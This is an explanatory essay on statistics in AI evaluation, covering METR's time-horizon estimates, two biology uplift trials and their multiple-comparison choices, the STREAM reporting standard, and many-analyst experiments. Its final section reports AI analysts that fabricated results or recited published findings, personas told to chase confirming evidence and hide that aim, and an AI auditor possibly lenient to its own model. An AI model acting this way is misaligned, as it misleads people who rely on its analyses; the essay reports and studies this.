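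Policy debates also draw on the trend across models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's plot helped prompt calls to slow AI development. But the plot covers a limited range of work. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

### The regularisation correction

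Regularisation penalises extreme values when an analyst fits a model. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR explained the mistake in a note of 20 March 2026 and reviewed the other choices that might affect its estimates.

A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model because most of the data lie at shorter task lengths, where the model usually succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of three-hour tasks. A curve through that point with a β of 0.6 reaches 50% at 12.3 hours, while one with a β of 0.7 reaches it at 10.1 hours. The steeper curve has a longer 80% horizon, 83 minutes compared with 73.

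The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It also made growth over time look slightly slower, because the penalty it removed had tended to lower the horizons of weak models. The penalty had also generally lowered 80% horizons for all models.

### Failures on easy tasks and the shape of the curve

AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on such tasks, so even a few failures affect the fit a lot. If the curve gave a failure a 0.1% chance, that failure counts about ten times as heavily against the fit as one with a 50% chance. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

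METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's result on every task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some kept the logistic curve but gave all models the same slope or capped success at 99.5%. Others used curves that fall more gradually at the extremes, or averaged the success rates of tasks with similar lengths. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest available tasks.

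To compare the curves, METR repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks and predicted the results on it from the rest. The version with one slope for all models predicted best. METR's figures imply that it would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the published estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Predictive accuracy is a useful criterion because it doesn't favour a longer or shorter horizon, but no test on these tasks can show which curve is right beyond 30 hours.

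### Task weights and public tasks

METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 tasks from one family together count as much as four unrelated ones. Either removing these weights or leaving out the 66 shortest tasks changes the horizons by less than 10%. METR's weights matter much less than the weights on Gringras's four benchmarks, which could reverse a result.

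The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so they could have been in a model's training data. Leaving out these tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

A few machine learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench account for almost all of that fall, or nearly five hours of the published horizon. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, but says that using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice.

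### Noise in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each task's length were known exactly. Yet METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempt times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of about four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many tasks have few successful attempts or none.

These errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest recorded times, because those times are more likely than others to be too high. A model that completes these tasks therefore appears to have a longer horizon than it does.

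METR tried two corrections. The simpler one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The other, SIMEX, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to what it would be with no noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

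| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published in March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | about 10 to 11 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise with SIMEX | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The reductions overlap, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. If they were independent, using one slope and adjusting for noise would give an estimate of just over five hours, but applying both gives 7 hours 51 minutes.

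### METR's conclusions

METR concluded that most reasonable alternative modelling choices lower recent models' 50% time horizons, but that the results generally stay within the very wide 95% confidence intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

The alternative modelling choices matter even though the intervals are wide. METR calculates an interval by resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, then refitting the same type of curve each time. The interval therefore allows for a different selection of tasks, but not for a curve of the wrong shape or for errors in the human times. If the logistic curve overstates the horizon by 30%, the whole interval is too high.

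The finding that most alternatives lower the horizon also depends on which ones METR tried. In its January note, METR said using the arithmetic mean of human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The March note had listed this change among those it couldn't cover.

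How much these modelling choices matter depends on the decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours. Opus 4.6 is above that limit in the first three rows of the table and below it in the last three, so a developer who chose the analysis after seeing the results could avoid the safeguards. But if the developer has to show that the horizon is below eight hours, none of the analyses is enough. The upper end of the published interval was 66 hours, and even if it were reduced by the same proportion as the lowest estimate in the table, it would still be about 29 hours.

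### How few tasks support the longest horizons

Late in 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the time, only 14 of METR's 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. When METR resamples its tasks, some samples contain few of the long tasks that the model failed, so they give little evidence of where its success rate drops below half. One of the original paper's authors wrote in the January note that he didn't know whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

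Later that month, METR (2026) released the set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates, which are noisier, for the other 26.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth per year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new estimates have a slightly different estimand.

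METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

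Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Longer tasks should show more clearly where the best models start to fail. But timing people on them is expensive, and if METR has to estimate most of the task lengths, noise in those lengths could become a bigger problem.

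### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

One outside critic pointed out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range of the leading models' horizons in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. The critic also argued that developers train heavily on this kind of work, so progress on METR's tasks might not carry over to other tasks.

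METR largely accepts this in its January note. It says that the number of tasks was originally adequate but was becoming a problem, and that any task a program can grade could also serve as training material. It defends the long-run trend rather than the individual estimates. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings, so a factor-of-two error at one end would change the doubling time only slightly.

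That is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but it doesn't help someone assessing the risk from one new model. It is also a weaker defence of recent changes in the trend. The note acknowledges that if METR has systematically misjudged the lengths of its longest tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The critic also suspected that assuming a logistic curve makes steady exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves produce the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian's account supports the reply, because the horizon estimates don't use the models' release dates.

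### Growth curves that agree only about the past

Another outside analyst fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. One was exponential, two allowed faster-than-exponential growth, and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different predictions.

A METR researcher responded that the other curves might not fit the older data, which go back to 2019. The analyst then added those data and reported that the fits were still similar. METR says on its page that an exponential curve fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that there is no evidence of growth slowing. But it acknowledges that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, so small differences in early data can produce very different final levels.

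METR and the analyst therefore disagree less about forecasts than about how well the curves fit the past. The January note says that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how growth accelerates moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's data provide little information about that assumption.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's plot shows both as the same tenfold increase.

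Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted unseen results better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures. The curves changed the estimates most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some estimates outside METR's intervals. Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks, which METR's curve couldn't show.

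### Changes before and after a new model's results

For each new model, METR reuses the tasks, human times, curve and weights from the current version of its method. Because it settled these before seeing the model's results, it can't have chosen them to suit that model. Some decisions come later. METR picks the scaffold using a separate small set of tasks, but it is only after the main runs that human reviewers decide whether to overturn a success that looks like cheating. Rerunning the curve-fitting code can't show how much those rulings affect the estimate.

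METR corrected the regularisation mistake 11 days after publishing its first estimate for Opus 4.6. Its reason for the change didn't depend on the result, and it applied the correction to every model. But the results might still have influenced when someone looked for a mistake. Gelman and Loken would ask whether METR would have checked the code that month if the estimate for Opus 4.6 had been unremarkable.

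Published code and data can't answer that question, but they let anyone run the old and new methods on the same results and see what a correction changed. They also let outsiders try changes that METR hasn't made. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is better evidence that the trend is robust than METR's assurance alone.

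METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to stop developers training on them, so outsiders can't check the instructions or grading for those tasks. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test from the published material whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

Later changes would be easier to trust if METR also announced in advance how it would choose between methods, so that the choice couldn't depend on which estimate anyone preferred. For example, it could commit to using the curve that best predicts task families left out of the fit. Under that rule, METR would have chosen the shared slope in March 2026, which would have lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about 30%.

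## Two trials of whether AI helps people with biology tasks

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with an AI system than without it, whereas METR measures what a system can do alone. Uplift trials tend to be small because people are expensive to recruit. Two such trials on biology tasks made nearly opposite choices about the main outcome and the correction for multiple comparisons. Neither found a significant effect in its main analysis, but the data don't rule out a real effect in either trial.

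### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse risky questions.

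Each participant did five written research tasks, and OpenAI recorded five outcomes for each task. Expert graders, who didn't know which answers had involved GPT-4, scored accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10. The other two outcomes were the time taken and how difficult the participant found the task.

Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of the differences was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

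### Correcting for as many as 50 tests

OpenAI ran a one-sided t test for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two groups, for a total of 50 tests. If GPT-4 made no difference and the tests were independent, an average of 2.5 tests would be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

A Bonferroni correction for all 50 tests divides the 5% threshold by 50, so each test has to reach 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated. OpenAI doesn't state what number it divided by. If it counted only the ten accuracy tests, the threshold would be 0.5%.

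Suppose that scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure) and that GPT-4 truly raises experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on every task. The last row of the table below averages each person's five scores, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between any two of them.

| Test of experts' accuracy | Level | Smallest significant gain | Chance of missing the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
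| One task, no correction | 5% | 0.95 points | 54% |
| One task, corrected for 10 tests | 0.5% | 1.52 points | 86% |
| One task, corrected for 50 tests | 0.1% | 1.85 points | 95% |
| Average of five tasks, no correction | 5% | 0.63 points | 25% |

Correcting for 50 tests lowers the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the study from 92% to 5%, but it raises the chance of missing a real gain on a given task from 54% to 95%. Experts had five tasks on which a gain could show up, but the chance that at least one of the five accuracy tests would be significant at the corrected 0.1% level is still at most 27%, which is a high risk of false reassurance for a study meant to warn of danger.

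### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI didn't need the Bonferroni correction. He said it suits researchers who try many comparisons with no prior hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. Marcus called the result the opposite of p-hacking because the correction made an effect look weaker than it was, though he thought this was probably inadvertent.

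He also said that a single t test on all the accuracy scores together would have been significant. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference would be significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no adjustment. As the table shows, a pooled test is much more sensitive because it avoids the correction and averages out some of the noise in the five scores.

Walsh (2024), reviewing the study alongside one by the RAND Corporation, noted that the same differences could have been significant with more participants. With the invented standard deviation, a gain of 0.88 on one task would just reach significance at the 0.1% level with about 100 people in each arm.

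Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, and among experts the GPT-4 arm did better on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 arm happened to get the more able experts, it would tend to do better on every task. If the differences on the five tasks were correlated at 0.5, the probability that all five would favour GPT-4 by chance would be 1 in 6.

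Marcus also pointed to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. A one-sided exact test of this difference gives a p-value of 0.17. He chose the comparison after seeing the results, and multiple-comparison corrections exist for such cases.

### What can be said for OpenAI's choice

Marcus's main point is right about what to estimate. A safety evaluator first needs to know whether GPT-4 helps at all, while fifty separate tests measure where it helps. But researchers have to choose a single uncorrected test before they see the data, and OpenAI's report names no primary outcome and mentions no preregistration. Total accuracy looks like the obvious choice once the results are in, but completeness or the number of people with high scores might look obvious too.

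A less severe correction would have been easy to defend. Testing total accuracy separately in experts and students requires two tests, each at the 2.5% level. Testing all five outcomes, averaged over the tasks, in both groups requires ten tests, each at the 0.5% level. OpenAI's footnote gives no p-value for total accuracy and doesn't make clear whether it covers the experts, the students or both, so readers can't tell under which of these corrections the result would be statistically significant.

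OpenAI could also have used a permutation test that accounts for correlations between the outcomes. The analyst keeps each person's 25 results together, randomly reassigns who had GPT-4 within each group, and records the largest of the 50 test statistics. After thousands of reassignments, a statistic from the actual assignment counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded maximums. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, and when outcomes are as correlated as accuracy and completeness probably are, it usually misses fewer real effects than a Bonferroni correction.

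OpenAI itself cautioned that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find dangerous information, that its sample could detect only very large effects, and that false negatives may do far more harm than false positives in this kind of work. It kept the sample small partly to limit how many people learned about biological threats.

The main weakness is the phrase "at most", because a non-significant result can't establish an upper limit. Under the invented assumptions, the 95% interval for the experts' average gain would run from about 0.1 to 1.6 points. Whether 1.6 points on this scale is mild depends on how much it would help someone dangerous, and OpenAI said nobody yet knew what size of gain would matter.

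### A trial with one registered main outcome

Marcus wanted a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test without a Bonferroni correction. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used much the same statistical design, but with novices. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The primary outcome was completing all three tasks in the core sequence.

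Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to succeed. With about 75 people per arm, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference. But five people in the internet arm (6.6%) and four in the AI arm (5.2%) succeeded. The one-sided p-value was 0.759. The test was only for a benefit from AI, so the p-value is high whenever the AI arm does slightly worse. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI had no effect.

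Because there were so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The internet arm had five successes, so the AI arm would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet arm's success rate, for the result to be significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

OpenAI ran many statistical tests and corrected for all of them, which made it harder for any one result to reach significance. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing one main outcome, but it turned out to be so hard that only nine people achieved it.

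### How large an effect the intervals allow

Here are the primary outcome and the four secondary outcomes, which are success on the individual tasks after an introductory one:

| Outcome | Difference, AI minus internet (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Task 2, cell culture | +13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
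| Task 3 | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Task 4 | +6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Task 5 | +3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The risk ratio is the AI arm's success rate divided by the internet arm's. For the primary outcome, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

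The trial rules out the effect it was designed to find when the effect is measured as a difference, but not when it is measured as a ratio. The expected difference was 21.6 points, far above the upper limit of 6.9. The expected ratio was 40.4 ÷ 18.8, or 2.15, which is well inside the interval for the ratio. A developer who wanted to reassure people could report the difference, and a critic could report the ratio, from the same nine successes. The ratio seems more relevant to how many more people could succeed at something that very few can do now. The difference is more relevant to the chance that one particular novice succeeds because of AI.

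### The secondary and Bayesian results

Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons among the secondary outcomes. They argued that each task tests a different skill and that a correction would be too conservative. That fits Vaccaro and colleagues' advice to use lenient corrections in uplift studies. Without a correction, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 18.5% of the time if AI had no effect.

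The cell-culture result comes closest to significance. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the internet arm succeeded. The p-value was 0.025, above the 0.0125 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for four tasks would set. Hong and colleagues had planned this as a supporting analysis. It leaves out 25 people, including two in each arm who had succeeded at the task. Selecting people by attendance could bias the comparison if AI affected who stayed, but the two arms lost almost the same number.

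They write in their discussion that AI access improved performance on the cell-culture task, which is a stronger claim than the planned test on all 153 people supports. The AI arm also finished that task about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), which is some evidence for the claim, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues also fitted Bayesian models to all five tasks together, using partial pooling across tasks and allowing for differences in skill between participants. The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 for a hypothetical new task of the same kind. Given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

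For the core sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The direction of the effect changes because the model also uses results from tasks on which the AI arm did better. The model gives a 77.8% probability that AI increases completion of the core sequence, roughly equivalent to a one-sided p-value of 0.22.

Hong and colleagues built these models after the results were in, so they could have chosen among many versions. They compared four and used cross-validation, which scores each model on data left out of the fit, to pick one. The models of individual participants scored clearly better than those that used only task totals, which scored about −363 or lower. Partial pooling across tasks hardly changed the participant-level score (−309.0 with it and −310.8 without). They report that all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though the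 estimates for individual tasks differed.

A further analysis divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This count has the same problem as Marcus's coin tosses, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The paper's ordinal model avoids the problem by using only the furthest step each person reached on each task. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. That is moderate evidence of some benefit, and it fits the paper's conclusion that AI gave a modest advantage without a large increase in completed work.

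### When the analysis plan was fixed

By their own account, Hong and colleagues made their decisions in this order:

1. Before the participants started, they registered the trial, including the primary outcome and a one-sided z test, which compares two proportions using a normal approximation.
2. During the trial, they relaxed some of the intermediate criteria.
3. After the trial had started but before unblinding, they registered a full statistical analysis plan. It replaced the z test with Fisher's exact test, because the normal approximation is unreliable when so few people succeed.
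4. After the trial ended but before unblinding, they lowered the success threshold for one core task to a fifth of its original level, because limits on the materials they had supplied made the original too demanding.
5. They unblinded the data and ran the planned tests, then added the Bayesian models.

Unblinding is when the analysts learn who was in which arm. Until then, only two coordinators knew, and they had no part in the design, the grading or the analysis. The registration and the later plan are both public, so readers can check what changed between them.

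If the blinding held, nobody could have chosen the new test or threshold because it favoured one arm. Blinding also almost completely prevents these choices from raising the false-alarm rate. Fisher's test calculates how often random assignment alone would put at least as many of the successes in the AI arm as were observed. If AI had no effect, the combined results from both arms would be unrelated to who was assigned to which arm, so choosing a threshold from those results, or switching to Fisher's test based only on the total number of successes, can't push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

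Blinding is much less effective against false reassurance. Analysts can still see from the combined results how many people succeeded, and so roughly how much power the trial has. Without knowing who was in which arm, analysts who hoped to find no effect could set a very demanding threshold or choose a conservative test. Hong and colleagues instead lowered the threshold, which could only add successes.

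The change from the z test to Fisher's test made uplift slightly harder to detect. With five successes in the internet arm, a significant result would have required 12 successes in the AI arm under the z test and 13 under Fisher's test. The change made no difference to the primary outcome, because the AI arm did worse and no one-sided test for a benefit could then be significant.

The choice of test did make a difference for cell culture, where the ordinary z test gives a p-value of 0.042 on all 153 participants and Fisher's test gives 0.059. The reason for switching didn't apply to this task, because 95 people succeeded at it. But with a continuity correction, which some software applies by default, the z test also gives 0.059. The evidence is nearly the same under all three tests, so it matters little which side of 0.05 the p-value falls on.

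The plan also couldn't prevent new analyses after unblinding. The Bayesian models and two of the subgroup analyses weren't in the plan, and Hong and colleagues label them as unplanned.

### What a claim of "no meaningful uplift" would need

A small or noisy trial can easily miss a real uplift, so showing that any uplift is below some level requires an equivalence test. For safety, only the upper bound matters, so the evaluator chooses the smallest uplift that would be a concern and checks whether the upper confidence limit is below it.

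Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit and set no such margin. Their method for the difference in success rates gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 5.4 percentage points, so the trial would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with one of 5. On the ratio scale, the limit is roughly 2.2, so the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. Anyone choosing the margin or the scale now would already know whether the trial would pass.

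A trial designed to rule out uplift would need to be much larger. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, ruling out an uplift of 5 percentage points with 90% power takes about 420 people per arm, and ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes about 500. At eight weeks per participant, that would be extremely expensive.

Hong and colleagues make one upper-bound claim, that the Bayesian interval excludes average effects above about 2.6-fold. This bound is useful, but it depends on the statistical model and applies to a typical single task rather than the whole sequence. They call such an uplift "likely modest", which describes the estimate of 1.42 better than the upper limit of 2.6. They also warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since it tested AI models from mid-2025 and users who often struggled to get good answers from them.

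### What STREAM asks evaluators to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. The criteria that bear most on statistics ask for:

- the scores that would show a model has or lacks the capability, and whether the evaluators set them before or after the test
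- summary statistics, with a reason for choosing them
- a confidence interval or similar measure, and the number of runs
- results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none
- the size, qualifications and recruitment of any human comparison group, with its results and their uncertainty
- the evidence that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party

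McCaslin and colleagues wrote this version for benchmarks and say it isn't sufficient for uplift trials. For those, they add provisional advice, including that evaluators should state what the trial had enough power to show. Neither of the two biology trials is a developer's full model report, but both can be compared with the items that matter most to their conclusions:

| Item | OpenAI (2024) | Hong and colleagues (2026) |
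|---|---|---|
| Result that would rule uplift in or out | Treats 8 out of 10 as concerning, without saying when it chose this | Registered a test for a benefit, but no level that would rule one out |
| Uncertainty of the main result | Text gives average gains without intervals | Intervals for both the difference and the ratio |
| What the trial had power to show | "Only very large effect sizes" | Power for two effect sizes |
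| Advance registration | None mentioned | Primary outcome and test, then a full plan before unblinding |

Hong and colleagues report much more, but neither trial had a criterion, set in advance, for what result would count as reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of how a developer might set one. The developer registers five warning signs with government institutes and moves the model to a higher risk level if at least three of them occur. One of the signs is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. The trial by Hong and colleagues would easily rule out an uplift of 30 points. But with a starting rate of 6.6%, an uplift that large would mean more than five times as many successes, so a developer using this margin could miss a fourfold increase.

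STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a trial too small to detect any effect could still meet every criterion. None of its 28 criteria covers how many tests the evaluators ran or how they corrected for multiple testing, a gap that the dispute over OpenAI's study makes plain. For an uplift trial, the report should name the primary outcome, list every test, and give p-values with and without the correction. It should also date each change to the plan and state who could see the group assignments at the time.

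## Many analysts, human and AI, given the same data

OpenAI and Marcus drew different conclusions from the same 100 people's scores. Researchers study this kind of disagreement by giving many analysts the same dataset and question, and letting each decide how to answer it.

In the best-known experiment, *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect.

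That dataset may have been unusually open to interpretation. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) therefore randomly sampled 100 published studies for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* and had at least five people reanalyse each one. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect, but only 34% of the estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

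For 34 of the 100 studies, every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion. If each had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, five reanalysts would all agree on only about 22% of studies, so the disagreements were concentrated in certain studies. The reanalysts had seen the published papers, which may have drawn some of them towards the original method.

### How the AI analysts worked

Experiments like these with human analysts take months or years to organise. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used language models instead. Each AI analyst had a Python session, a command line and a file editor, and worked without human help for up to an hour. It received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact estimand, then decided how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. It had to report an estimate, a 95% interval, a p-value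 and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| The football data from the 29-team study | Dark-skinned players get more red cards | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
| METR's trial of AI coding tools | AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer | Ratio of average completion times with and without AI |
| US election surveys since 1948 | People who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely | Standardised regression coefficient |

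Human teams sometimes disagree because they estimate different quantities, and fixing the estimand removes that source of disagreement. The datasets also differ in how likely a model is to have seen the answer in training, because the football result is famous, METR's trial is recent, and the survey question has no well-known answer. METR's trial is an uplift trial, so that part of the experiment directly tests the analysis of an AI evaluation.

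Bertran and colleagues used four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and ran each with five different personas set by its instructions. One persona was neutral, one was a sceptic who suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was an enthusiast who believed it but was told to keep to sound practice. The fourth, a confirmation-seeking persona, was told to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis, using one-sided tests and favourable variance estimates. The fifth and most extreme was also told that maximising this evidence was the primary goal and that it should not mention the exercise in its report.

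### What the AI auditor removed

In pilot runs, some analysts invented their results and others recited published findings without analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output. The auditor scored 13 aspects of each analysis, such as whether it targeted the right estimand, and gave an overall verdict. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

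| Persona | Excluded, all models | Excluded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Excluded, Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Enthusiastic | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57% | 48% | 84% |

The auditor caught much of the aggressive searching, but its standards are open to question. It excluded the smallest share of runs by its own model, Sonnet 4.5, either because those analyses were better or because it was lenient towards them. Furtmann and Gerard (2026) report in *Beyond Sycophancy* that AI reviewers gave different verdicts on identical descriptions of research methods, depending on the vendor and on whether the reviewer was a consumer product or a programming interface. The reviewers' most common fault was recommending changes to sound methods. A different auditor might therefore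 have kept a different set of runs.

The runs that passed still disagreed widely. On the survey question, estimates ranged from negative to positive, and p-values fell on both sides of 0.05. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to choices such as how many variables to adjust for, how to calculate standard errors and whether to pool election years. Because every analyst had the same data, none of this spread came from sampling variation.

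### Steering without a visible error

Moving from the sceptical persona to the most confirmation-seeking one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the survey data and 66 points on METR's trial, with the football data in between. The gap was smaller among runs that passed the audit, but it remained. Most of the shift came from the instruction to search. The sceptical and enthusiastic personas, which had opposite expectations but no such instruction, differed only modestly.

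An analysis that passes an audit may contain no mistakes. Its covariates, exclusions and standard errors can each be reasonable even if the analyst chose them because they supported the hypothesis. A reviewer can't tell from the method alone why the analyst chose it. The auditor also had the whole transcript, which readers of a published report usually don't have.

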